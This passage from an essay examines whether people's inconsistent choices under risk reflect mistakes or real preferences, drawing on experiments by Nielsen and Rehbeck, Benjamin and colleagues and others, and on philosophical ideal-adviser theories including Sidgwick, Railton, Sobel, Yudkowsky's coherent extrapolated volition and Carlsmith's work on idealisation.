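When researchers in Osnabrück repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments, 60 people violated the principle before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards. The total barely changed because 32 of the original 60 switched to following the principle after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it after reading Allais's. The two kinds of violation were about equally common before the arguments, but afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the opposite one.

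If everyone had a purified preference that obeyed the principle, good arguments should have moved people only towards obeying it. Deference to the experimenters doesn't fully explain the switching, since Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did. But each person read only the argument against their own choice, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided after reading both.

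In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky presented arguments for and against Savage's principle before people chose. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling. In the Allais problem, participants rated the argument against the principle as more compelling, yet most chose as the principle requires. A person's opinion of an argument therefore doesn't reliably predict what she will choose, and it's not obvious whether an economist should count the opinion or the choice as her considered view.

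### Endorsing a rule, then breaking it

Someone who reads an expert's argument may change her answer to please the expert. To reduce this risk, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow before showing them any gambles. The 110 participants were mainly students at Ohio State University. The six rules included transitivity and independence. Independence says that mixing the same third gamble into two others should not change which of them you prefer. Expected utility theory relies on this rule, and people who choose Allais's pattern break it.

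Participants who accepted a rule let the experimenters use it to choose for them. If a participant accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could give her A rather than C without asking her. If she did not accept it, she made that choice herself. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, to find out whether people would agree to anything. Under the opposite of transitivity, she would get C. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 11% of the time.

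They then chose among gambles that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. The violation rate was 30% for rules they had accepted and 24% for rules they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Finally, participants saw each violation beside the rule they had accepted, and could change their gambles, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. The table gives the share of violations that ended each way, omitting a few mixed responses.

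| Rule | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take better chances of the larger prizes) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Opposites of the rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices of gambles and a standard rule, they changed the choices nearly four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these changes as corrections of mistakes, but they don't conclude that violations of the rules are mistakes in general.

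Participants may not have thought through every choice they left uncorrected. Dominance was the most popular rule, with 90% of participants accepting it, and it's hard to see why anyone would want worse chances of winning the same prizes. Yet participants left about half of their violations of it uncorrected. Some were probably tired, and others may not have understood how the rule applied to the gambles in front of them.

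The results also look different when economists examine the rules separately. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the data and asked whether people corrected their gambles to fit each rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found reliable evidence of this for only two rules. One was transitivity, and the other says that if you choose one option from three, you should still choose it after one of the other two is removed.

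Independence, the rule at stake in the Allais paradox, was not among them. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Hardly anyone could think good reasoning requires the opposite, so many of these participants must have been confused or gone along with whatever rule was on the screen. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their gambles to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that more reflective people are more inclined to change their choices to fit independence.

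Bayle and his co-authors also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. The rule was accepted by 78% of participants and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% accepted two rules that contradict each other. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The original finding therefore held up for this rule, but participants left most of their violations uncorrected. Bayle and his co-authors suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it, but also that the rule may be too complex for them to see that they have broken it. If they are rejecting the rule, they are not making a mistake by their own standards, but if they can't see that they have broken it, they may be.

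### Giving people a reason to refuse

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that made it easier to reject a rule. They dropped the opposites, which may have made the standard rules look more attractive by comparison. They also showed participants how the payoffs of two gambles lined up, as in this pair:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
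|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so dominance requires choosing A. But someone who looks at the last column may imagine getting nothing from A and learning that B would have paid €30. If she wants to avoid that regret, she has a reason to choose B that she would not see in a list of only the prizes and probabilities.

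The main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four rules. Participants accepted dominance 83% of the time, but accepted a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle only 40% of the time. Everyone could then revise all the relevant choices, including people who had rejected a rule or followed it perfectly. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if they still broke the rule and did not accept it. About a quarter of all cases fit one of these categories, and 70% of those were intentional.

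Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues also left out such cases, the share of transitivity violations classed as intentional fell from 73% to 43%. Their own method may overstate that share, because participants left their opinion of a rule unchanged about 90% of the time, and someone who rejected a rule because they didn't understand it and then changed nothing would count as breaking it on purpose.

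These experiments suggest that many people want their choices to be transitive and correct them when they see a cycle, but there is little sign that people generally regard the Allais pattern as an error. The experiments can't establish a general rate at which people recognise their mistakes, because the rate depends on which rule is tested, how the choices are displayed and who gets the chance to revise.

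### What a changed answer means

Benjamin and his co-authors tested whether people revise their choices when facing something closer to an important decision. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investment plans that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. In one version, the safer plan offered a 50% chance of $150,000 a year and a 50% chance of an even gamble between $108,000 and $52,000. The riskier plan replaced the $150,000 with an even gamble between $225,000 and $108,000.

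The researchers also showed students the same plans as overall odds, with the probabilities of the stages multiplied together. The safer plan then offered a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Across the amounts they used, 25% of students chose the safer plan when they saw the stages and 43% chose it when they saw the overall odds.

The researchers later showed students their conflicting choices side by side, asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations, and let them change either choice, both or neither. They also showed pairs that were already consistent, to check whether students would change their answers merely because someone had asked. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of consistent ones. By the end of that session, students showed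 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%, and 5.3% of the possible cycles, down from 38.1%.

One kind of inconsistency did not become less common, with a rate of about 14% at both the beginning and the end. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether reaching that choice had required turning down a safe plan, which expected utility theory treats as irrelevant. The same students corrected many of their other inconsistencies, so they were probably not just reluctant to revise. Some may have thought that what they had given up mattered.

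When students revised an inconsistent pair, the researchers asked them why. The most common answer, at 46%, was "I made a mistake when I first chose". Another 38% chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for the rules, arguing that deliberation helped students understand their preferences better. But the second answer, taken literally, describes a new preference, so a student who gave it may have been right about what she wanted when she first chose. Only about 1% said they had answered as they thought the experimenters wanted, but people who defer to an authority may not notice or admit it.

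The second session also helps distinguish discovery from construction. If revision uncovers settled preferences, a student's revised choices should agree more closely across the two sessions than her initial choices did. Agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, and from 72.5% to 77.7% among students who happened to face the same amounts of money both times. The researchers take the increase as evidence that students were moving towards the same preferences each time. But it is modest next to the fall in inconsistencies, so students seem to have improved much more at choosing consistently within a session than at reaching the same choices a few weeks later.

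The case for calling a choice a mistake is strongest when the student had failed to see that the two displays showed the same odds. She misunderstood her options, and an economist can show this with arithmetic, without knowing what she wants from retirement. Bernheim's rule would allow the economist to discard her earlier choice for the same reason that it allows discarding a low valuation from someone who has forgotten about compound interest.

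### Plott's hypothesis and the price of a gamble

The economist Charles Plott proposed in the 1990s that people have consistent preferences but discover them only through thought and experience. If this discovered-preference hypothesis is right, the inconsistencies that psychologists find in the laboratory come from inexperience, and should disappear as people practise, see the results of their choices and compete with more skilled people. Markets provide all of these conditions, so the hypothesis gives economists a reason to trust preferences that persist in a market.

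Preference reversal is one of the hardest inconsistencies for the hypothesis to explain. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. In each pair, one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. For example, the first might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. In 1979, Plott himself and David Grether published experiments they had designed to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted.

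Slovic and Lichtenstein explain the reversal by how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it for the bet's other features. Because the prize and the price are both in dollars, a prize of $16 pulls the price upwards. When people choose between bets, the chance of winning seems to matter more to them.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed most preference reversals to people overpricing the bet with the larger prize. Their evidence was that someone might price a bet at $6 but take $5 in cash when offered a choice between the cash and the bet. This makes the price a mistake only if the choice was correct. One could equally say that the person underrates the bet when choosing, because its poor chance of winning stands out beside a certain $5. Both methods are ordinary ways of finding out what people want, as when an auctioneer asks for prices or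 a shopkeeper observes choices, and neither gives people false information about the bet.

Experience in markets does reduce some of these inconsistencies. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that preference reversals disappeared in repeated auctions where people competed and received feedback, and they took this as support for Plott. In 2009, however, Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found that market experience could also create new inconsistencies, depending on the kind of experience. Trading should not do this if it merely helped people discover consistent preferences.

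In 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggested another explanation for the convergence that markets produce, which is that people's valuations move towards the prices they have just seen. They found signs of this in repeated auctions. The price of a lottery ticket reflects what other people will pay for it, and is little evidence of how much a particular bidder enjoys or fears risk. A bidder who adjusts her valuation to the last price may become consistent, but she has taken her preference from the market rather than discovered her own.

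People also become somewhat more consistent when they get another chance to choose, even without a market or an argument to prompt them. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which participants faced 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their average score on an index of consistency with expected utility theory, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Nobody had told the participants which rule to follow, so the rise is evidence that some first choices were careless. It closed only about a quarter of the gap to full consistency, though it might have been larger if participants could have revised every choice.

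Plott's hypothesis is therefore plausible for people who are learning how a task works, such as new credit card users who find out about late fees. It is less plausible as a general account of why people revise their choices, because thought and experience can change what people want as well as reveal it.

### Which desires a person stands behind

Even if someone changes her mind on reflection and would do so again, we still need a reason to let her second thought override her first. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of such a reason in 1971, when he argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A drug addict has a first-order desire to take the drug, but he may also have a higher-order desire that this craving not move him to act. If it moves him anyway, Frankfurt calls him an unwilling addict. A willing addict has the same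 craving and takes the same drug, but is glad to have the craving and would not want to lose it.

This distinction makes the test of recognition more precise by focusing it on whether a person endorses the desire she acts on. An outside observer can't tell this from her behaviour. Norma, who drinks wine at a party while wishing that she could stop, resembles the unwilling addict. Sugden's Jane also breaks a resolution, but she is unlike the addict because she decides at the table that life should have room for spontaneity.

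Frankfurt used higher-order desires to explain free will and personhood, and did not offer them as a measure of welfare. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still a desire, and it is not clear why it should have more authority than the one it is about. Someone may wish she didn't want cake only because she has spent the morning looking at diet advertisements. Her higher-order desire may then depend on context as much as her appetite does. It can show that she is in conflict with herself, but an economist needs a further reason to give it priority over her desire for cake.

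In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described the political danger of taking sides too readily. He argued that people who hold the ideal of positive liberty, or being one's own master, often divide a person into a rational higher self that pursues what will satisfy her in the long run and a lower self of impulse and passion. They may then identify the higher self with her "real" self, and eventually with something larger, such as a nation or a class. Rulers who think this way can ignore what people actually want and "bully, oppress, torture them in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

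Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be justified. He objected to the further claim that they are not being coerced at all, because their real selves have already consented. The cafeteria director who moves the fruit forward is very different from the tyrants he had in mind, since every dish remains on offer. But she would make a similar error if she reasoned that a customer must really want fruit because it is better for him. If she instead defended her display by saying that she cares about his health, he could at least reply that he cares about other things.

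Psychologists have since found evidence that people do identify one another's real selves in this self-serving way. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments on how people decide which part of another person is his true self. Some participants read about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Others read about a man who believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to find the first man's true self in his feelings and the second man's in his beliefs. Participants tended to favour whichever side of the man they approved of, rather than consistently favouring reason or emotion.

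These judgements were about strangers in short stories, and they don't show that nobody has a true self. But they are a good reason to distrust an observer who claims to know which of two conflicting choices expresses a person's true self. An economist who values health may sincerely believe that Joe's regret at the mirror expresses his true self, while one who values pleasure may believe that his choice at the counter does. Asking Joe himself would at least avoid this bias.

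### Whether people want help with self-control

Sugden and Sunstein disagreed about what people say when asked about their choices. In a 2017 article, Sugden questioned whether people want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles. Much of Thaler and Sunstein's case rested on the assumption that people who overeat, smoke or drink too much regard this as a failure of self-control. Sugden thought Thaler and Sunstein had not shown this. Someone who eats a large dessert may know the risks, wish desserts were healthier and still be content with her decision.

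Sunstein replied in 2018 with a small online survey. He told about 200 people that many people believe they have a self-control issue, such as eating too much or not saving enough, and asked whether they had one themselves. About 70% said they did. He concluded that self-control problems are common and that people who have them may well welcome a nudge.

Sugden was not persuaded, and the survey is weak support for Sunstein's argument. Telling people that a problem is widespread makes it easier to admit to, and may also suggest the answer. The question covered issues "large or small", so it included minor regrets, such as occasionally eating a second biscuit. Someone who admits that she eats too much may also not want her canteen rearranged, because she prefers to deal with the problem herself or thinks the remedy would be worse.

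Better evidence comes from what people do when they can restrict themselves. In an experiment that Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published in 2006, a bank in the Philippines offered some clients a savings account that locked their money away until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% of those offered the account opened one. It is hard to explain why they would give up access to their own money if they were content with how they would otherwise spend it, though some may have wanted to protect it from relatives. The other 72% may have had no problem, or may not have realised they had one. The result suggests that Sugden underestimated how many people want such help, but it doesn't support giving the same help to everyone.

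The canteen director could learn more by asking the same customers at the counter, when they are hungry, and again at their desks in the afternoon. Each time, she could remind them of both the pleasure of the cake and the benefits of the fruit. If a customer always says he wants the fruit in front, that is good evidence that taking the cake is a mistake by his own standards. The electricity customer who switched to a more expensive supplier would presumably also give the same answer each time. But if a customer asks for help at his desk and resents it at the counter, his answers depend on context too, and the director still has to decide which one to act on.

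## Whether an ideal process of reasoning can be specified

If a customer asks for fruit at his desk and cake at the counter, the canteen director might try to work out what the customer would ask for if he knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly. Harsanyi defines true preferences in terms of the answer but doesn't explain how to find it. Other philosophers have described the reasoning in more detail. If one of them has succeeded, purifiers can answer the complaint that they never say what correct reasoning is.

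### Four definitions of a person's good

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good on the whole as what he would now want if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the results of everything he could do. The forecast had to be "emotional as well as intellectual". For example, someone thinking of becoming a surgeon would need to know the hours, the pay, and how it feels to lose a patient.

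In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody praises or rewards her, so only facts and logic affect what she wants. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it. Someone who has feared dogs since one bit her might lose the fear by often recalling how rarely dogs bite. But Brandt accepted that some desires might be too deeply rooted to change, and counted those as rational too. By this standard, a man who hoards money because he grew up poor has a rational desire to hoard if no amount of thinking about his bank balance would remove it.

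Peter Railton pointed out in 1986 that what a fully informed person wants for herself may be wrong for an uninformed one. She has no use for a guidebook, while a lost tourist needs one. Railton therefore defined a person's good as what a fully and vividly informed version of him, free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory. In his example, Lonnie feels ill on a trip abroad and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

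John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which plan of life a person would choose with what he called deliberative rationality. She takes effective means to her ends, prefers a plan that achieves everything another does and more, and prefers better chances of success. If several plans pass these tests, she imagines carrying each one out, with all the relevant facts in view, and picks the one that best fulfils her more fundamental desires. She can stop deliberating when further thought is no longer worth the effort. Rawls accepted that a good life for a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass consists of counting them.

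None of these definitions specifies how much health a person should give up for pleasure. This appeals to anyone who wants to avoid imposing values on her, but it means that what is good for her depends entirely on how she would react to the facts. If her reaction varies with how she takes them in, the definitions don't determine what is good for her.

### The same facts in different forms

In 1988, David Velleman argued that Brandt's instruction to represent the facts vividly does not specify which representation to use. A person can represent the same fact in words, figures or pictures, and each may affect her desires differently.

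In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, people's choices depended on whether they read that 200 people would be saved or that 400 would die. Asking them to imagine the outcome more vividly might only strengthen the effect, because some would picture 200 families reunited and others would picture 400 funerals.

Brandt could reply that an ideally informed person would use both descriptions, but that person would still have to decide how long to dwell on each and which to consider last. Sugden's drinker could study a table of risks, visit a liver ward, or spend an evening with friends who have drunk happily for 50 years. Each would teach him something true, but it is hard to say what mixture would give him a correct impression of the facts.

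The objection is weaker when every accurate way of presenting the facts leads to the same desire. Lonnie will presumably want clear fluids whether a doctor explains his dehydration in words or with a diagram, because he already wants to feel better and only needs to learn how.

### One judge for many lives

The difficulty is greater when a person is choosing between whole lives, such as those of a surgeon and a musician. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. A judge who only reads reports about the two lives may miss what can be learned only by living them. If she lives both, the first changes how she experiences the second. In Sobel's example, a judge who has already had many kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who has never kissed anybody.

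She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online outline of Sobel's argument, calls this the amnesia version and the other the serial version. Amnesia would preserve the first kiss, but the judge would still have to compare the lives afterwards. As a surgeon she may have thought music was self-indulgent, and as a musician that surgery left no room for joy. The facts about the two lives don't determine which attitude she should take when comparing them.

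Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that anyone could survey all her possible lives from a "birds-eye point of view" and appreciate each one properly, because a person may need a certain temperament to appreciate a life, and some temperaments exclude others. Rosati also argues that a person might not recognise any authority in the judgements of an adviser who had this view of her possible lives. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser may not care about the same things.

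In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) is drawn to tying a person's good to her own motivations, since this explains why she should take an interest in it. But he also thinks her fully informed counterpart would be too different from her for its motivations to seem relevant (quoted in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*). Sobel made the related point that the limits these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, a father may treasure his daughter's first concert because he has only one daughter and she will have only one first concert. An adviser who remembered raising thousands of children might find that hard to take seriously.

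Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies to Sobel and others that an adviser's recommendations remain closely tied to the recipient's psychology. An adviser who isn't thirsty can still recommend clear fluids to Lonnie, because she starts from his condition. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals among their motivations, so that an adviser has to consider the kind of person they want to be. These replies help if the adviser keeps the original person's concerns, but they are less convincing if learning about thousands of lives would have replaced those concerns.

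Other defenders think the critics demand too much precision. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties, and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, without having lived it. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument depends on requiring an adviser who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet in every conceivable case.

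This is a good defence of ideal advisers as a source of evidence. An economist who treats informed preferences as fallible signs of welfare, as Hausman does, can tolerate some mistakes by the adviser. It is a weaker defence of theories on which the adviser's verdict makes something good for a person. If she can be mistaken about which life is better, something other than her verdict must determine which life is better, and a defender of such a theory has to explain what that is.

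*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* rejects as untenable the version of the theory that relies on a fully informed adviser. It requires only accurate information and considered judgement about the options at hand, and how much information is needed depends on the person and the choice. This standard is enough for Lonnie, who needs to learn one fact about milk. It is harder to apply to the choice between surgery and music, because another year of experience in either might change the person's mind, and someone has to decide when she has learned enough.

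### Two lives in two orders

Suppose a judge has to compare Life A and Life B. Judged alone, A is worth 6 and B 6.5, but whichever life she lives last gains 1 point.

| How she judges them | Life A | Life B | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 6 | 6.5 | B |
| A first, then B | 6 | 7.5 | B |
| B first, then A | 7 | 6.5 | A |

She has the same information after either sequence and has made no logical error, but she reaches opposite verdicts depending on the order. A theory that defines her good as whatever she prefers after living both lives needs a reason to favour one order.

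One possible reason is that the extra point is a distortion. If the last life scores higher only because it is fresher in her memory, she could correct for that as ice cream tasters do, by varying the order and averaging the scores. A would then score 6.5 and B 7. Averaging is sensible for choosing a flavour, because the taster wants to know what each one is like without the lingering taste of another.

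But the extra point might be something she has learned. Suppose A is a quiet life in a village and B is a career in emergency medicine. After years of night shifts, she may notice and enjoy things about the village that she would otherwise have overlooked. Averaging would count half of this appreciation, and it is not clear why half is the right amount.

Another suggestion is to use the figures for each life alone. The actual person will lead only one of these lives, and she won't arrive in the village with memories of a hospital, so what matters is how each life would go for someone who hasn't experienced the other. This is a good argument for B, but it relies on figures that are stipulated in the example. To put 6 and 6.5 on the same scale, someone must already have compared the lives. If a judge can compare them only by living both, she must have lived them in some order.

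Order doesn't change which life scores higher if B's lead over A is larger than the value of coming last. For example, if A were worth 5 alone, it would score only 6 when she lived it last, which is still less than B's 6.5. Order-dependence is therefore a minor problem if its effects are small compared with the differences between lives. They may not be small, since years in a monastery or an army can change what a person thinks a good life is. Ten lives can also be lived in 3,628,800 different orders.

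### Why correct a desire at all

David Enoch argued in 2005 that subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, have no good reason to idealise her desires. He compared idealising desires to replacing a watch's battery, which people do because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be right and wouldn't need repair. Similarly, a person who improves her desires by learning more seems to assume that some things are good for her regardless of what she wants, and that informed desires are a better guide to them.

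A subjectivist could justify idealising desires by saying that actual desires give implausible results and idealised ones give better results. Enoch regards this as ad hoc, since it gives no independent reason to idealise. He makes an exception for philosophers who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value, as several prominent subjectivists do.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the kind of theory he had criticised in 1994. He agrees that correcting a desire presupposes some independent facts, but these can be facts about what an option is like, not about whether it is good. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she could not have with him. Sobel argues that a desire formed with an accurate understanding of an option is more genuinely a desire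 for that option. This gives subjectivists a reason to prefer informed desires without assuming that the marriage would be good or bad for her.

He also denies that informed desires must seem alien to the person whose good they determine. Visitors to a new town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might create a desire they don't have yet.

Sobel's defence is persuasive, but it supports only part of what purifiers want. It justifies giving people information and helping them to imagine their options, but not giving them complete self-control, which Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a good decision requires. Norma knows what the wine at the party tastes like and what it will do to her. When she reaches for a glass, she wants the wine as it really is, so an accurate forecast gives no reason to side with her earlier resolution.

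It also doesn't tell us which of several accurate presentations to use. If someone prefers one medical programme after picturing the survivors and another after picturing the dead, both preferences respond to real features of the programmes. Sobel still regards the difficulty about first kisses as a serious objection that his defence does not remove.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a process of idealisation as the initial aim of a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes only where they agreed. Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to write their own moral principles into the system because they might get them wrong.

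In Yudkowsky's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. This is the same kind of correction as in the case of Lonnie's drink, and hardly anyone would object to it.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This conclusion is attractive, but it favours what Fred wishes he wanted over what he wants, so it raises Watson's question about why a desire about a desire should have more authority than the desire itself.

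Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable its result is. Muddle is how much the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance reflects how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he would need long education and argument to accept some other conclusions and might never understand others.

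These measures make Yudkowsky's proposal more cautious than earlier ideal-adviser theories. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down instead of guessing. It should also be more willing to obey a warning than a positive instruction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have. He is even stricter about people helping one another. He thinks they shouldn't act on what a friend would want unless the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable judges and too fond of interfering.

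The process still needs a starting point because, as Yudkowsky writes, "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The programmers must supply a first definition of volition that is good enough to find a better one. He hopes that the AI could then work out what definition people would want and replace its own. But he allows that different starting definitions might lead either to the same final definition or to different ones, each of which would lead the AI to keep it. The two sequences of lives in the table show how the final definitions could differ even for one person.

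Extending the process to everyone adds further choices. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%, though later in the essay he doubts whether such rules belong in the starting definition. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist curious about a mathematical puzzle. If the hunter-gatherer studied long enough, he might come to care about the puzzle too, but it is hard to say whether he would have discovered something he had always been disposed to value or become a different sort of person. In a later restatement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes combining all the possible end points of humanity's reflection and keeping what has the most coherent support among them. The result would depend less on any one path, but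 someone would have to decide which end points to include and how to weigh them.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anything could make one procedure the right one. It might be right whatever the person thinks of it, or because she now favours it, or because she would favour it if she were idealised. He found problems with all three answers.

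Full information is the most plausible candidate for a procedure that is right regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could follow, and warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether to trust this being or regard it as an alien that happens to have started out as him. More information doesn't settle the question, because the being already has all of it.

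The procedure a person now favours may not be the right one, because she may be undecided between several or mistaken about which is best. For example, if she trusts a certain way of reflecting and then learns that it would make her stop caring about her friends, she can reasonably doubt the method rather than the value of her friendships.

If the ideal procedure is the one a person would favour after idealisation, the definition is circular, and far too many procedures could meet it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Its readers would say that the book had opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it might call it brainwashing. The judge of the two lives is in a similar position. After living B and then A, she prefers A and may say that living B taught her to appreciate it. If she lives them in the opposite order,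 she may say the same about B.

A vote among a person's idealised selves may not settle the matter either. Thoma's flat-hunter could resolve her cycle into any of three rankings: C, E, D; D, C, E; or E, D, C. If three idealised selves each held one of these rankings, two of the three would prefer D to C, two would prefer E to D, and two would prefer C to E. The majority's preferences would therefore form the same cycle she started with. Another voting rule might break the cycle, but someone would have to choose that rule.

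Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her hypothetical selves as advisers and decide for herself how far to follow them. He thinks this decision partly creates her values rather than only discovering them. A purifier may object that this is too lenient, since people can ignore any adviser they dislike. But Carlsmith still accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they value. He also thinks some choices, such as devoting one's life to eating bricks, would be mistakes because practically none of a person's plausible idealised selves would endorse them.

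### How far procedures agree

All reasonable reasoning procedures may lead to the same answer. This seems true of Lonnie's drink, Fred's diamond and the customer who switched to a more expensive electricity supplier. Each of them wants something definite and is wrong about how to get it, so the order in which they learn the facts and how vividly they imagine them make little difference. In such cases, an economist can speak of a purified preference without choosing a theory of ideal reasoning.

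Whether an ideal process of reasoning can be specified depends on what makes a procedure reasonable. A blow to the head is clearly not reasoning. Carlsmith considers a more general test, which is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. An orator who could talk his audience into anything would fail this test. But so would growing up in a town, since people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also fails to exclude the novel, which influences readers through its content. If we instead excluded every procedure that led to egoism, we would get agreement by deciding beforehand that egoism is wrong.

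Reasonable procedures may also agree on some comparisons and not on others. Both orders favour B over a life worth 5 but disagree about a life worth 6. A person's purified preferences would then have gaps, much as Bernheim's ranking does where choices conflict. Carlsmith points out that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be bald. In the same way, a theory of someone's good can be useful without ranking every pair of lives. Many important decisions are probably like this, since most ways of thinking about a career would rule out some options and leave several.

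When the procedures disagree, choosing between them is a value judgement. Whoever decides that the judge should live B first, or should picture the survivors and not the dead, has in effect decided what is good for her. SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit could easily be such a case, because he already has the facts and lacks only a way to weigh them.

Nobody can observe a fully informed person, so there is little evidence about how often procedures would disagree. The retirement experiment by Benjamin and colleagues gives a small hint, since having students review their answers made their choices only slightly more stable between sessions. The students reflected briefly, and longer reflection might have brought their answers closer together or uncovered new disagreements.

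A customer might want fruit after picturing a clinic and cake after picturing a birthday party. He could decide which exercise to trust and ask the canteen director to go by it. If he chose the clinic, she would have good reason to put the fruit in front. But she would be acting on a decision he had just made, and he could have chosen the party without getting any fact wrong.

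## Whether choices alone can separate values from errors, and what preference models in AI assume

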